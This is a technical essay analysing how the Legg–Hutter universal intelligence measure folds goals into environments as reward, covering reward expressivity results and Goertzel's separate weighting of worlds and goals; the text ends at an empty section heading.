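# Goals as part of the environment in universal measures of intelligence

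## What does the Legg–Hutter measure add up, and where is the goal in it?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how intelligent an agent is, where an agent can be anything that chooses actions in response to what it perceives. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set it out briefly in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The measure adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. Researchers still use it in theoretical work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, uses it to give an account of superintelligence some formal basis.

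In this framework, the environment issues the reward. A single environment therefore contains two things that people ordinarily distinguish: a world, which determines what the agent observes after each action, and a goal, which determines how good the resulting history is. Changing either one produces a new environment. The main property the measure might miss by treating these changes alike is retargetability, which is how easily and reliably someone can give an agent a new goal while the agent keeps its skill and knowledge.

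Legg and Hutter at first kept goals and environments distinct. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looks for common features. One is that intelligence depends on how well an agent adapts to "different objectives and environments". Legg and Hutter condensed these features into a single definition, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their wording still mentions both goals and environments, but "wide range" now applies only to environments. Legg and Hutter first merged the two through their choice of vocabulary, before introducing any mathematics. Their longer 2007 paper says that an intelligent individual must do well across environments, situations, tasks and problems, and then calls all of these "environments".

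### Actions, observations and rewards

Formally, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and the exchange goes on without end. Actions and perceptions come from finite sets of symbols, and each reward is a rational number between 0 and 1. A history looks like this: o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂o₃r₃a₃…

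The agent, written π, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, written μ, is a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next pair of observation and reward. Neither definition restricts how the probabilities are produced, so a person pressing keys or an enormous look-up table would count as an agent.

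Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses, before they settle, whether they will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is $1 (both coins) for a correct guess and $0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased enough, guessing 0 or 2 wins more often, and an intelligent player would notice this after some rounds and switch.

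Scoring an agent in such a game means adding up its rewards, and which of two agents scores higher can depend on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with another that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails by about 900 to 936 after 1,000.

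The usual device in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward, is a discount factor γ that shrinks each reward according to its delay. Legg and Hutter did not want a free parameter in a definition of intelligence. They also point out that an agent with γ = 0.95 looks only about 20 cycles ahead, and that for any such horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then simply its expected total reward:

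V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

Here E is the average over all the histories that π and μ could produce together, weighted by probability. Legg and Hutter note that the rewards already include the preference between earlier and later reward. One would naturally think of that preference as part of a goal, and it too is now part of the environment.

The coin game doesn't meet the new condition, because a dollar per win adds up without limit. Suppose instead that a win in round k pays 2^(−k) dollars, which keeps the total below $1. Three versions of this game then give the following values.

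| Environment | V if the agent always guesses 1 | V for the best fixed guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins, payment for a right guess | 0.50 | 0.50 (guess 1) |
| Fair coins, payment for a wrong guess | 0.50 | 0.75 (guess 0 or 2) |
| Coins that land heads 90% of the time, payment for a right guess | 0.18 | 0.81 (guess 2) |

The second game differs from the first only in its goal, and the third differs from the first only in its world. The measure counts them simply as three environments. A player can notice the bias in the third game by watching the coins, but can discover the new goal in the second only from the payments, because the coins fall exactly as they did in the first.

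### The weights and the sum

There are infinitely many environments, so an average cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity on average.

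The habit works only on average and can fail in a particular case. In another of their examples, a questioner gives the player $10 for every "Yes" until the thirteenth round, when the questioner will shoot the player for giving that answer. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer in that round, given what the player knows. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition.

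To make simplicity precise, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of bits x it is

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x,

where U is a fixed universal computer, the reference machine, on whose choice the lengths somewhat depend. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it in a loop. A long random string has high complexity, since hardly any program for it is much shorter than the string itself. To extend the idea from strings to environments, one lists all the computable environments in a fixed order and takes K(μ) to be the complexity of μ's number in the list. An environment is computable if a computer can calculate its probabilities. What happens in it may still be random, so coin games qualify.

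The weight of an environment μ is 2^(−K(μ)), a distribution also known as the universal prior. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 100 bits has a weight below 10^(−30). *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that, because the weights fall so steeply, performance in environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

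A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. The environment still gets a tiny weight because its description is long. They accept this because they apply Occam's razor to hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward. By the same logic, the program whose length K measures has to specify both the world and the rule for assigning reward. K gives only the program's total length, not how many bits specify each part.

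The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is a weighted sum over every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to that environment. The weights add up to less than 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

No symbol in the formula stands for a goal. Legg and Hutter describe the goal as "implicit in the environment". Genewein and colleagues state explicitly that an environment combines dynamics with a reward function, and that the average runs over all computable environments with all computable reward functions. The sum therefore covers a vast range of both goals and worlds, and it cannot separate the reward an agent earns by coping with unfamiliar worlds from the reward it earns by coping with unfamiliar goals.

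The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI initially treats the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its probabilities for which environment it is in. After each perception, it updates those probabilities by how well each environment predicted the history so far. It then considers every way the future could unfold and picks the action with the greatest expected total reward. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average. AIXI's top score partly results from how Υ was designed, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. The score is therefore not much independent evidence that Υ captures intelligence.

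AIXI treats the goal the same way the measure does. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, AIXI's hypotheses cover reward functions as well as dynamics, so it learns what earns reward by the same inference it uses to learn how the world behaves.

Neither AIXI nor Υ is computable. No program can calculate K in general, and even if K were known, calculating the expectations would take an impractical amount of computation. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call this the major drawback, because the definition is theoretical and can't be applied directly to a real agent. Legg and Hutter had suggested estimating Υ by generating random programs, using them as test environments and weighting the results by program length. Since exact values of Υ can't be calculated for real systems, the 2007 paper instead argues that some agents would score higher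 than others.

### Why the goal arrives as a reward

Legg and Hutter give reasons for putting the goal in the environment. They argue that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would have no observable consequences. The agent therefore needs a goal and has to know what it is. They reject building the goal into the agent because that would limit each agent to a single goal. Explaining the goal in words works for people, but it assumes far too much of agents in general and does not get very far even with a dog or a cat.

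Legg and Hutter choose an extra signal with the simplest possible meaning, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's task is to get as much of this reward as it can. Its goal is permanently fixed in a narrow sense, but flexible in a broader sense because they don't specify what causes reward, which could be winning a game or solving a puzzle. They compare this to training a dog that only ever wants treats, where the trainer decides which trick earns them.

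Legg and Hutter reject the built-in goal because they want to be able to tell the same agent about different goals, which comes close to asking for retargetability. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* explains when reward could provide this. The paper's two requirements for a general AI are that it can solve any solvable task and that people can steer it toward a particular one. A strong enough reward-maximiser would meet both, as long as solving the intended task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do.

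The reward channel also has a drawback, which Legg and Hutter mention when they discuss tests of animal intelligence. If reward is the only way to convey the task, then solving the task and learning what the task is become "confounded", and one has to interpret the results with care. An animal that fails may lack the skill, or it may not have worked out what earns the food. Legg and Hutter adopt the method anyway because they need something fully general, so V has the same problem. A low value in some environment could mean that the agent could not do what the goal required or that it was slow to discover the goal, and these are very different failures for anyone interested in retargetability.

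Legg and Hutter return to the placement of the goal near the end of the 2007 paper, in reply to the objection that a game of chess can easily respect a limit on total reward, but there is no obvious reason why the universe should. They answer that, strictly speaking, the universe does not reward anyone, and that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment. They argue against making this interpretation part of the agent, even though it is internal in humans, like the pain of touching something hot, because an agent in full control of its own reward could simply give itself the maximum. They write that a "more accurate framework" would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but they consider it "sufficient just to fold this goal mechanism into the environment" for their current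 purposes. In the 2006 version, they had called the three-part arrangement the "most accurate framework".

They concede less here than the wording of the quotation suggests. The context shows that the separate goal system is there to give them a natural place to put the limit on total reward.

Neither version discusses how an agent responds when its goal changes, so folding the goal into the environment may be enough to define Υ but still be a poor way to study retargetability.

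Later work gives the environment and the goal separate symbols. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to pursue a utility function, a rule that scores whole histories, in environments that produce only observations. A best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. However, the goal is now part of the agent's definition, so a different utility function defines a different agent. Legg and Hutter had decided against building the goal into the agent in 2007.

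### What the measure penalises

Legg and Hutter's standard example of an agent that should score badly is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its V is very high in the environment that describes chess, but this term has a small weight because chess takes a fairly long program to specify. Deep Blue only plays chess, so it earns little in other environments, and its Υ is therefore very low.

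Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. It takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it gets a higher Υ than Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in many environments where Deep Blue picks up none. They find this ordering reasonable for a measure of general intelligence.

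They also observe that Kasparov would remain a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless "without significant human intervention". But a change of rules can alter either the world or the goal. If knights moved differently and checkmate still won, only the world would have changed. The goal would change if the pieces and the opponent behaved as before but the reward went to the side that got itself checkmated. Deep Blue would fail in both cases, and each failure would enter Υ as a low V in one more environment. The example is good evidence that the measure penalises narrowness, but because Deep Blue is narrow in both respects, the example cannot show whether the measure distinguishes between them.

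Engineers could presumably adapt Deep Blue to either variant, perhaps with much less work for one than for the other. Υ doesn't measure that work, because it scores a fixed agent and the adapted program would be a different agent with its own score.

The informal definition makes it easy to overlook that the goal is part of the environment. Richard Ngo's report *AGI safety from first principles* paraphrases Legg's definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. In June 2021 a reader objected that this was importantly different from achieving goals in a wide range of environments. Ngo replied that a reward function builds the goal into the environment, so "task" accurately describes what Legg and Hutter call an environment. The reader had not been aware of this.

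Ngo added that the agent's body is also part of the environment, and that the agent only sends it instructions. This is why he included "cognitive" in his paraphrase. Without it, readers might think a physically stronger agent is more intelligent. A robot that gets a longer arm has therefore entered a new environment, just as it has when its owners start rewarding it for stacking boxes instead of sorting them.

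## Can every combination of a world and a goal be written as one environment?

Most combinations can be written as one environment. If a computer can simulate the world and calculate the goal, and the goal assigns rewards step by step with a total of at most 1, a simple procedure combines the two. Most goals that assign value only to a whole history also fit, once that value is converted into step-by-step rewards. The exceptions include some goals about the infinite future, and goals that depend on the distribution of possible outcomes rather than on each outcome separately. Recovering the original world and goal from an environment is harder, because different combinations can produce the same environment.

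### Combining a world with a goal

Let ρ be a world, a rule that takes the observations and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next observation. Let g be a goal that gives a number to the history after each observation. The combined environment μ draws the next observation from ρ and pays whatever g assigns to the resulting history:

μ(oₖrₖ | o₁a₁…oₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁) = ρ(oₖ | o₁a₁…oₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁) if rₖ = g(o₁a₁…oₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁oₖ), and 0 otherwise

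Legg and Hutter call this folding. Earlier rewards do not appear in the formula because g already determines them. V(π, μ) then equals agent π's expected total score under g in the world ρ. Folding changes what the agent perceives, because the agent now receives its score as it goes along.

The two games with fair coins, for instance, come from folding two different goals into the same ρ.

The recipe requires ρ and g to be computable. A goal that rewards the agent for correctly judging whether a given program will ever stop running does not qualify, because no program can compute the rewards in every case. The rewards must also add up to at most 1 in every history. A goal with a fixed end, such as winning as many of 100 rounds as possible, meets this limit once every reward is divided by 100. A goal with no end needs rewards that shrink over time, like those in the coin games.

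Legg and Hutter are slightly inconsistent about which rewards an environment may use. They take perceptions from a finite set, but some of their examples give a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k, which requires infinitely many different rewards. Allowing infinitely many makes more sense here, because with only finitely many sizes of reward and a total of at most 1, an environment could give only a limited number of nonzero rewards.

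### Recovering the world and the goal

Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and observes only its rewards. In one environment, pressing A in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k) and pressing B gives none. In another, the rewards for A and B are swapped.

One can read this pair as one world with two goals, where the buttons only record which one the agent pressed, and somebody wants A pressed in the first case and B in the second. One can equally read it as two worlds with one goal, which is to get tokens out of a machine wired to A in one world and to B in the other. Every history has the same probability under both readings, so they describe the same two environments, with the same complexities and the same weights in Υ.

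The two readings differ on whether somebody would change which button gives reward by changing their mind or by moving a wire. But both are ways a person might alter the environment, and μ describes only what happens while the environment stays as it is.

Legg and Hutter's examples show how broad this ambiguity is. One of their environments gives a reward of 2^(−k) whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. Another is a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward and then receive 2^(−k) when it slides down in the next cycle. In each of these environments, the agent has two actions, observes nothing, and receives rewards fully determined by its past actions. Formally, they can therefore share one blank world and differ only in their goals, even though a slide sounds like a different place from a room with two buttons.

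Every environment μ can also be given the same goal by treating its reward as part of what the agent observes. The new world produces the pair (oₖ, rₖ) with the probabilities that μ gave it, and the goal is to maximize the sum of the observed rewards. Combining this world and goal into one environment gives back μ, except that the reward now appears twice. Every term in Υ therefore combines some world with the single goal of collecting reward. On this reading, Υ measures only the range of worlds in which an agent can achieve that goal.

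The same relabelling applies to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe it as uncertain about both the dynamics and the reward function, but one could equally say that it knows its goal from the start and is uncertain only about which world it is in.

One can always move the goal into the world, but the opposite move works only where the observations agree. If two environments give different probabilities to the same observations, no choice of goals will let them share a world.

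### Turning a judgement of the whole history into rewards

Many goals do not come as a series of rewards. A person may care about how a whole project turned out, which corresponds to a utility function u over complete, infinite histories. Cole Wyeth and Hutter give AIXI such goals in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, but they require u to be continuous. This means that as a history gets longer, the highest and lowest values of u still possible must converge to the value of u for the complete history. Roughly, anything that happens late enough can change u only slightly.

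The following conversion of u into rewards is an original derivation, not a published result. Suppose u is continuous and takes values between 0 and 1. Let m(h) be the lowest value that u can still take after the partial history h, and let m₀ be the lowest value it can take at all. After each observation, the environment pays the rise in this minimum:

rₖ = m(hₖ) − m(hₖ₋₁), with m(h₀) = m₀

Here hₖ is the history up to the kth observation. The payments are never negative, because a longer history leaves fewer possible continuations and the minimum over fewer possibilities cannot be lower. After n steps, everything in the middle cancels:

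r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = m(hₙ) − m₀

By continuity, m(hₙ) approaches u as n grows, so the total reward is u − m₀, which is at most 1. Since m₀ is the same for every agent, expected total reward ranks agents exactly as expected utility does.

Suppose an agent has two plants, A and B, and enough water for one of them each day for two days. Watering each plant once is worth 1, watering A twice is worth 0.4 and watering B twice is worth 0.1, so m₀ = 0.1. Nothing after the second day affects these values.

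| Plants watered | u | Paid after day 1 | Paid after day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, then B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, then B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent waters A first, the worst possible result rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.3. If it waters B first, the worst possible result is still 0.1, and the agent receives no reward until the second day. In every case, the rewards add up to u − 0.1.

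The environment also has to be able to calculate m. It can do this if a program can calculate u to any accuracy, because only finitely many partial histories need checking for each level of accuracy. Legg and Hutter require rewards to be rational numbers, and the exact minimum might not be one. In that case the environment can give slightly smaller rewards at first and add the difference later, scaling all the rewards down by a common factor if their total would otherwise exceed 1.

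Other reward schedules would give the same totals. For example, the environment could give all the reward on the second evening. The goal and the world would be the same, but a learning agent might behave differently because it would find out later which actions are rewarded. A shortsighted agent would also see a reason to water A first under the schedule in the table, but not if all the reward came on the second evening. So when a goal judges whole histories, folding is not unique in the forward direction either.

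Giving a reward equal to the rise in some running quantity is a standard device in reinforcement learning. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses it as potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best behaviour. Its example is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets the intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. If the runner values each improvement but does not mind slipping back, the best plan is to slip back and improve again indefinitely. The minimum m never falls, so an agent cannot exploit the rewards above in this way.

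Wyeth and Hutter use the same minimum for histories that break off, which arise because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a limited stretch of the future. One pessimistic way to assign such a history a utility is to take the lowest value it could still have reached. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, this value is the reward the agent has already earned.

### Goals about the infinite future

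Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Without it, one may not, as an example from Wyeth and Hutter shows. An agent is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so in cycle t. Pressing at some point is better than never pressing, but waiting one more cycle is always better than pressing now, so no policy is best.

This goal can still be folded into the environment. The lowest possible utility stays at 0 until the agent presses the button and then jumps to 1 − 1/t, so the conversion gives the right total reward. That total never exceeds 1, and the environment meets all of Legg and Hutter's conditions. Every agent has a definite V in this environment, although no agent has the highest V. The conversion uses only half of continuity, the requirement that the lowest possible utility approaches the actual utility.

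The goal "press the button infinitely often" fails in a different way. If the button always works, the obvious best policy is to press it in every cycle, but no scheme of non-negative rewards can express the goal. Such a scheme would have to give one total reward to all histories with infinitely many presses and a smaller total, d, to all the others. Any partial history could continue without another press and end with a total of d, so the rewards up to that point cannot exceed d. This is true at every point in a history with infinitely many presses, so its total cannot exceed d either.

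In the simple case, some rewards have the same best policy as the original goal of pressing a button forever. If the jth press earns a reward of 2^(−j), only an agent that never stops pressing gets a total of 1. But suppose an agent has to choose between two buttons. The first breaks after exactly ten presses, and the second works forever with probability 0.99 and otherwise never works. The first button has the higher expected total reward, about 0.999 compared with 0.99, but it has no value under the original goal, since ten presses are as bad as none.

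A goal about long-run average reward fails for the same reason, because no finite stretch of history affects the average. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating objectives. Two of them are long-run averages and linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually" that can state the infinite-press goal directly. They prove that each can express tasks that the other cannot. Neither fits entirely within Legg and Hutter's framework, which requires total reward to be finite.

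### Goals about the spread of outcomes

Some goals depend on the whole distribution of results a policy might produce, such as an investor's goal of maximising the median result. Consider one policy that always scores 1 and another that scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Both have a median of 1, so the goal ranks them equally. Their expected rewards are equal only if a score of 0 earns as much total reward as a score of 1. But then a policy that always scores 0 would have the same expected reward as one that always scores 1, even though its median is lower.

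*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) excludes the median of the rewards within a single history from a method for combining rewards over time, because no running summary of limited size is enough to calculate it. But an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can depend on the whole history, so a goal such as the median of the first hundred scores can be written into it.

Risk aversion alone does not prevent folding. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Scoring each history by the square root of its total expresses this preference, since the certain option then scores about 2.24 and the gamble averages about 1.66. The square root applies to each history separately, so the goal is an ordinary utility function and folds, given a suitable scale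 and limit on the total.

Whether a world and a goal can be written as one environment depends on whether the histories are scored before or after averaging. Suppose the goal for the two plants is to do as well as possible by the one that gets less water. An agent tosses a coin and gives all the water to A or all of it to B. One plant gets nothing in each history, so scoring the histories first gives 0. But each plant gets half the water on average, so averaging first gives a half. Only the version that scores the histories first can be written as one environment. Subramani and colleagues treat the two versions as belonging to separate families of objectives.

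### Markov rewards and the reward hypothesis

Some well-known results on the limits of reward concern Markov rewards, which are much narrower than the kind of reward in Υ. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest step, such as its current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they proved that there are combinations of a world and a task that no Markov reward can express.

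The original theorem states only that some worlds have an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho's later summary states that every finite world has one. This cannot be right as it stands, since a world with one state and one action allows only one policy.

One example is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. A policy's value is then one term for its action in the first state plus another for its action in the second. The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so if both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be too.

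Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small worlds that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists.

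Rewards that depend on the full history avoid this problem. In the grid, the environment can give a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k as long as every move has matched the first. The plant example has the same structure as the two-state one. Watering A on the second day gives a reward of 0 if the agent watered A on the first day and 0.9 if it watered B, so a reward that depended only on the day and the action could not work. If the state included a record of which plants had been watered, the same reward would count as Markov. Υ covers all computable rewards, including those that depend on the entire past, so the theorem does not limit what Υ can include.

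One of the examples remains a counterexample even when rewards can depend on full histories. Only one policy is acceptable in this task, and one of the rejected policies differs from it only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so no reward can separate them. A goal that scores histories cannot express a preference about what the agent would have done in another situation.

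Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the question from the other direction and ask what a goal must be like for rewards to express it. The reward hypothesis, due to the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express it exactly when it satisfies five axioms. The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory:

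- Completeness: for any two distributions, the goal either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. (This is a condition on probabilities, unlike Wyeth and Hutter's continuity, which concerns long histories.)

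Under the fifth axiom, adding the same experience t to the front of two possible futures may weaken the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it cannot reverse it. The utility of a history then breaks down step by step as u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where h is whatever follows t. The plant goal violates this axiom because after watering A it is better to water B, and vice versa.

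Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the full history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward can be the change in utility at each new step, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h is now the history before t. They regard this solution as trivial because it may require unlimited memory. That is not a problem for Υ, since Legg and Hutter put no limit on an environment's memory. The conversion above applies the same idea to goals that have a utility only for complete histories, and it uses the minimum to keep the rewards from being negative.

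No amount of memory helps with a goal that violates any of the first four axioms. Maximising a median violates independence. So does maximising one quantity without letting the average of another fall below a limit, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible without running a deficit on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries and breaks even, plan B makes 10 and loses $1, and plan C makes none and gains $1. The firm prefers A to B because B loses money. But a coin flip between A and C averages 2.5 deliveries and a gain of 50 cents, while a coin flip between B and C averages 5 deliveries and breaks even, so the firm prefers the flip between B and C.

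A goal that puts safety strictly first and considers speed only to break ties violates continuity, because no gain in speed makes up for any chance of an accident, however small. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a goal with several objectives only if that goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them, which rules out this kind of strict priority except in degenerate cases.

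Bowling and colleagues are more optimistic about penalising variance. In their example, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first result, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first result to the state. This recovers the best policy but not the full ranking. With a penalty of four times the variance, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than a certain 0. The independence axiom requires the gamble to be at least as good as a certain 0, because it only replaces half the chance of 0 with an equal chance of 1.

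Leaving these goals out of Υ matters little if a rational goal has to satisfy all four axioms. But if strict priorities or limits on average risk are reasonable goals, Υ omits part of what an intelligent agent might need to achieve.

### Rewards that depend on hidden facts

In one respect, folded rewards can express more than a utility function over the agent's actions and observations. Suppose the two plants are behind a screen, where the agent never sees them, and a hidden pipe that carries water to plant B may be blocked. The environment can base rewards on how well the plants grow, but a utility function over the agent's actions and observations has to give "watered A, then B" the same number whether or not the pipe is blocked.

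Such an environment generates a full record of the world, including the hidden facts, and uses the goal to compute a reward from that record. The agent receives only the visible part of the record and the reward. The reward may look random to the agent, because the same visible history can lead to different rewards. Bowling and colleagues allow for this when they consider a designer who sees more than the agent and sends it rewards based on the designer's own observations.

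*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, asks whether Legg and Hutter's measure could be restated in terms of utility functions and the two versions proved equivalent. One reply in the post is that they are not equivalent, because people's preferences are about states of the world, which the agent cannot fully observe. This is correct if the utility functions are defined only over actions and observations. If the agent's history also includes its rewards, "add up the rewards" is itself a utility function over that history. But information about the hidden state then reaches the agent only because the environment has already scored that state.

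A goal can depend on hidden facts about what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, and give the example of an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. The agent's history may not reveal whether a way back exists, but an environment with finitely many states can compute this from its own rules and reward the agent for keeping one open.

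## What changes when goals and worlds are given separate weights?

Υ gives each environment a single weight, so its users don't have to decide how much a world should count, or how much a goal should count in that world. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel separated these two decisions in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He wanted a definition closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are somewhat general but also specialised to particular environments and goals. He restated the definitions in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021).

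Separate weights make a limited difference, because every way of weighting worlds and goals separately is equivalent to some way of weighting whole environments. They do affect which weights people are likely to choose and how easily others can check that choice.

### Goertzel's definitions

In Goertzel's framework, a goal is a function that assigns rewards to finite histories. The agent receives this function as an input, along with its observations and rewards, and the function can change over time. The current goal determines the reward, so an agent that could evaluate the function would not need a reward signal. Goertzel keeps the signal anyway. An agent that cannot understand the function can therefore still learn from its rewards, which answers Legg and Hutter's objection to explaining the goal to the agent.

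Once the goal is separate, what Goertzel calls an environment is a world, written ρ here. The pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π is

Π(π) = Σ ν(ρ) γ(g, ρ) τ(g, ρ, |T|) V(π, ρ, g, T)

The sum runs over all worlds ρ, goals g and intervals of time T. Its terms are:

- ν(ρ), the weight of the world.
- γ(g, ρ), the weight of the goal g in that world. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)
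- τ(g, ρ, |T|), which is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of that length and 0 if it does not. Winning at chess, for instance, makes sense over a whole game but not over three moves.
- V(π, ρ, g, T), the total reward the agent can expect during T if it receives the goal g throughout.

Goertzel leaves ν and γ open. They can depend on program length, as the weights in Υ do, but they don't have to.

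Goertzel's definition treats time roughly. An interval of a given length can start in any cycle, so each world and goal can contribute infinitely many terms, and Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where the sum converges. The definition also doesn't specify which goal the agent had before the interval T began. This could matter a lot for retargetability, since an agent might do well with a goal it has always had but badly just after switching to it.

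A second definition, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, takes account of computing costs. Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into one quantity Q, and lets η(Q) be the probability that the agent uses that much. Each term in the sum is then multiplied by the average of 1/Q:

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(ρ) γ(g, ρ) τ(g, ρ, |T|) V(π, ρ, g, T) Σ η(Q)/Q

Dividing reward by computation can favour crude agents. In the game with biased coins, an agent that always guesses 1 earns 0.18. Suppose this takes one unit of computation, while an agent that watches the coins and adapts earns 0.5 using ten units. The crude agent then contributes 0.18 and the adaptive agent only 0.05. Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating low use of time, memory and energy as further goals for the agent, which avoids fixing an exchange rate between reward and computation.

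The third definition, intellectual breadth, measures how widely an agent's success is spread. It takes the share of the agent's weighted, cost-adjusted score that comes from each combination of world, goal and interval, and calculates the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share from one combination. If an agent earns everything in one combination, its breadth is 0 bits. If it earns equal amounts in four, its breadth is 2 bits.

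Suppose there are two household robots, four houses and four chores, with equal weights, equal costs and one interval for each chore. One robot can do all four chores but only in one house, while the other can only vacuum but can do so in any house. Each succeeds in 4 of the 16 house-chore combinations.

| | Π | Breadth | Part due to houses | Part due to chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four chores in one house | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
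| One chore in four houses | 0.25 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Both robots have the same Π and the same breadth, so neither number can be used to tell goal breadth from world breadth. The last two columns separate them, using the standard identity that the entropy of a world-goal pair is the entropy of the world plus the average entropy of the goal within each world. Goertzel doesn't make this split, but his separate symbols for goals and worlds make it possible. With Υ, one would first have to choose how to divide each environment into a world and a goal.

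Breadth can also fall when an agent improves. An agent that earns 0.1 in each of four combinations has a breadth of 2 bits. If it then earns 0.7 in one of them, its breadth drops to about 1.4 bits, although it can still do everything it did before. Goertzel regards breadth as largely independent of an agent's capability, so breadth has to be read together with Π.

### Joint and independent weights

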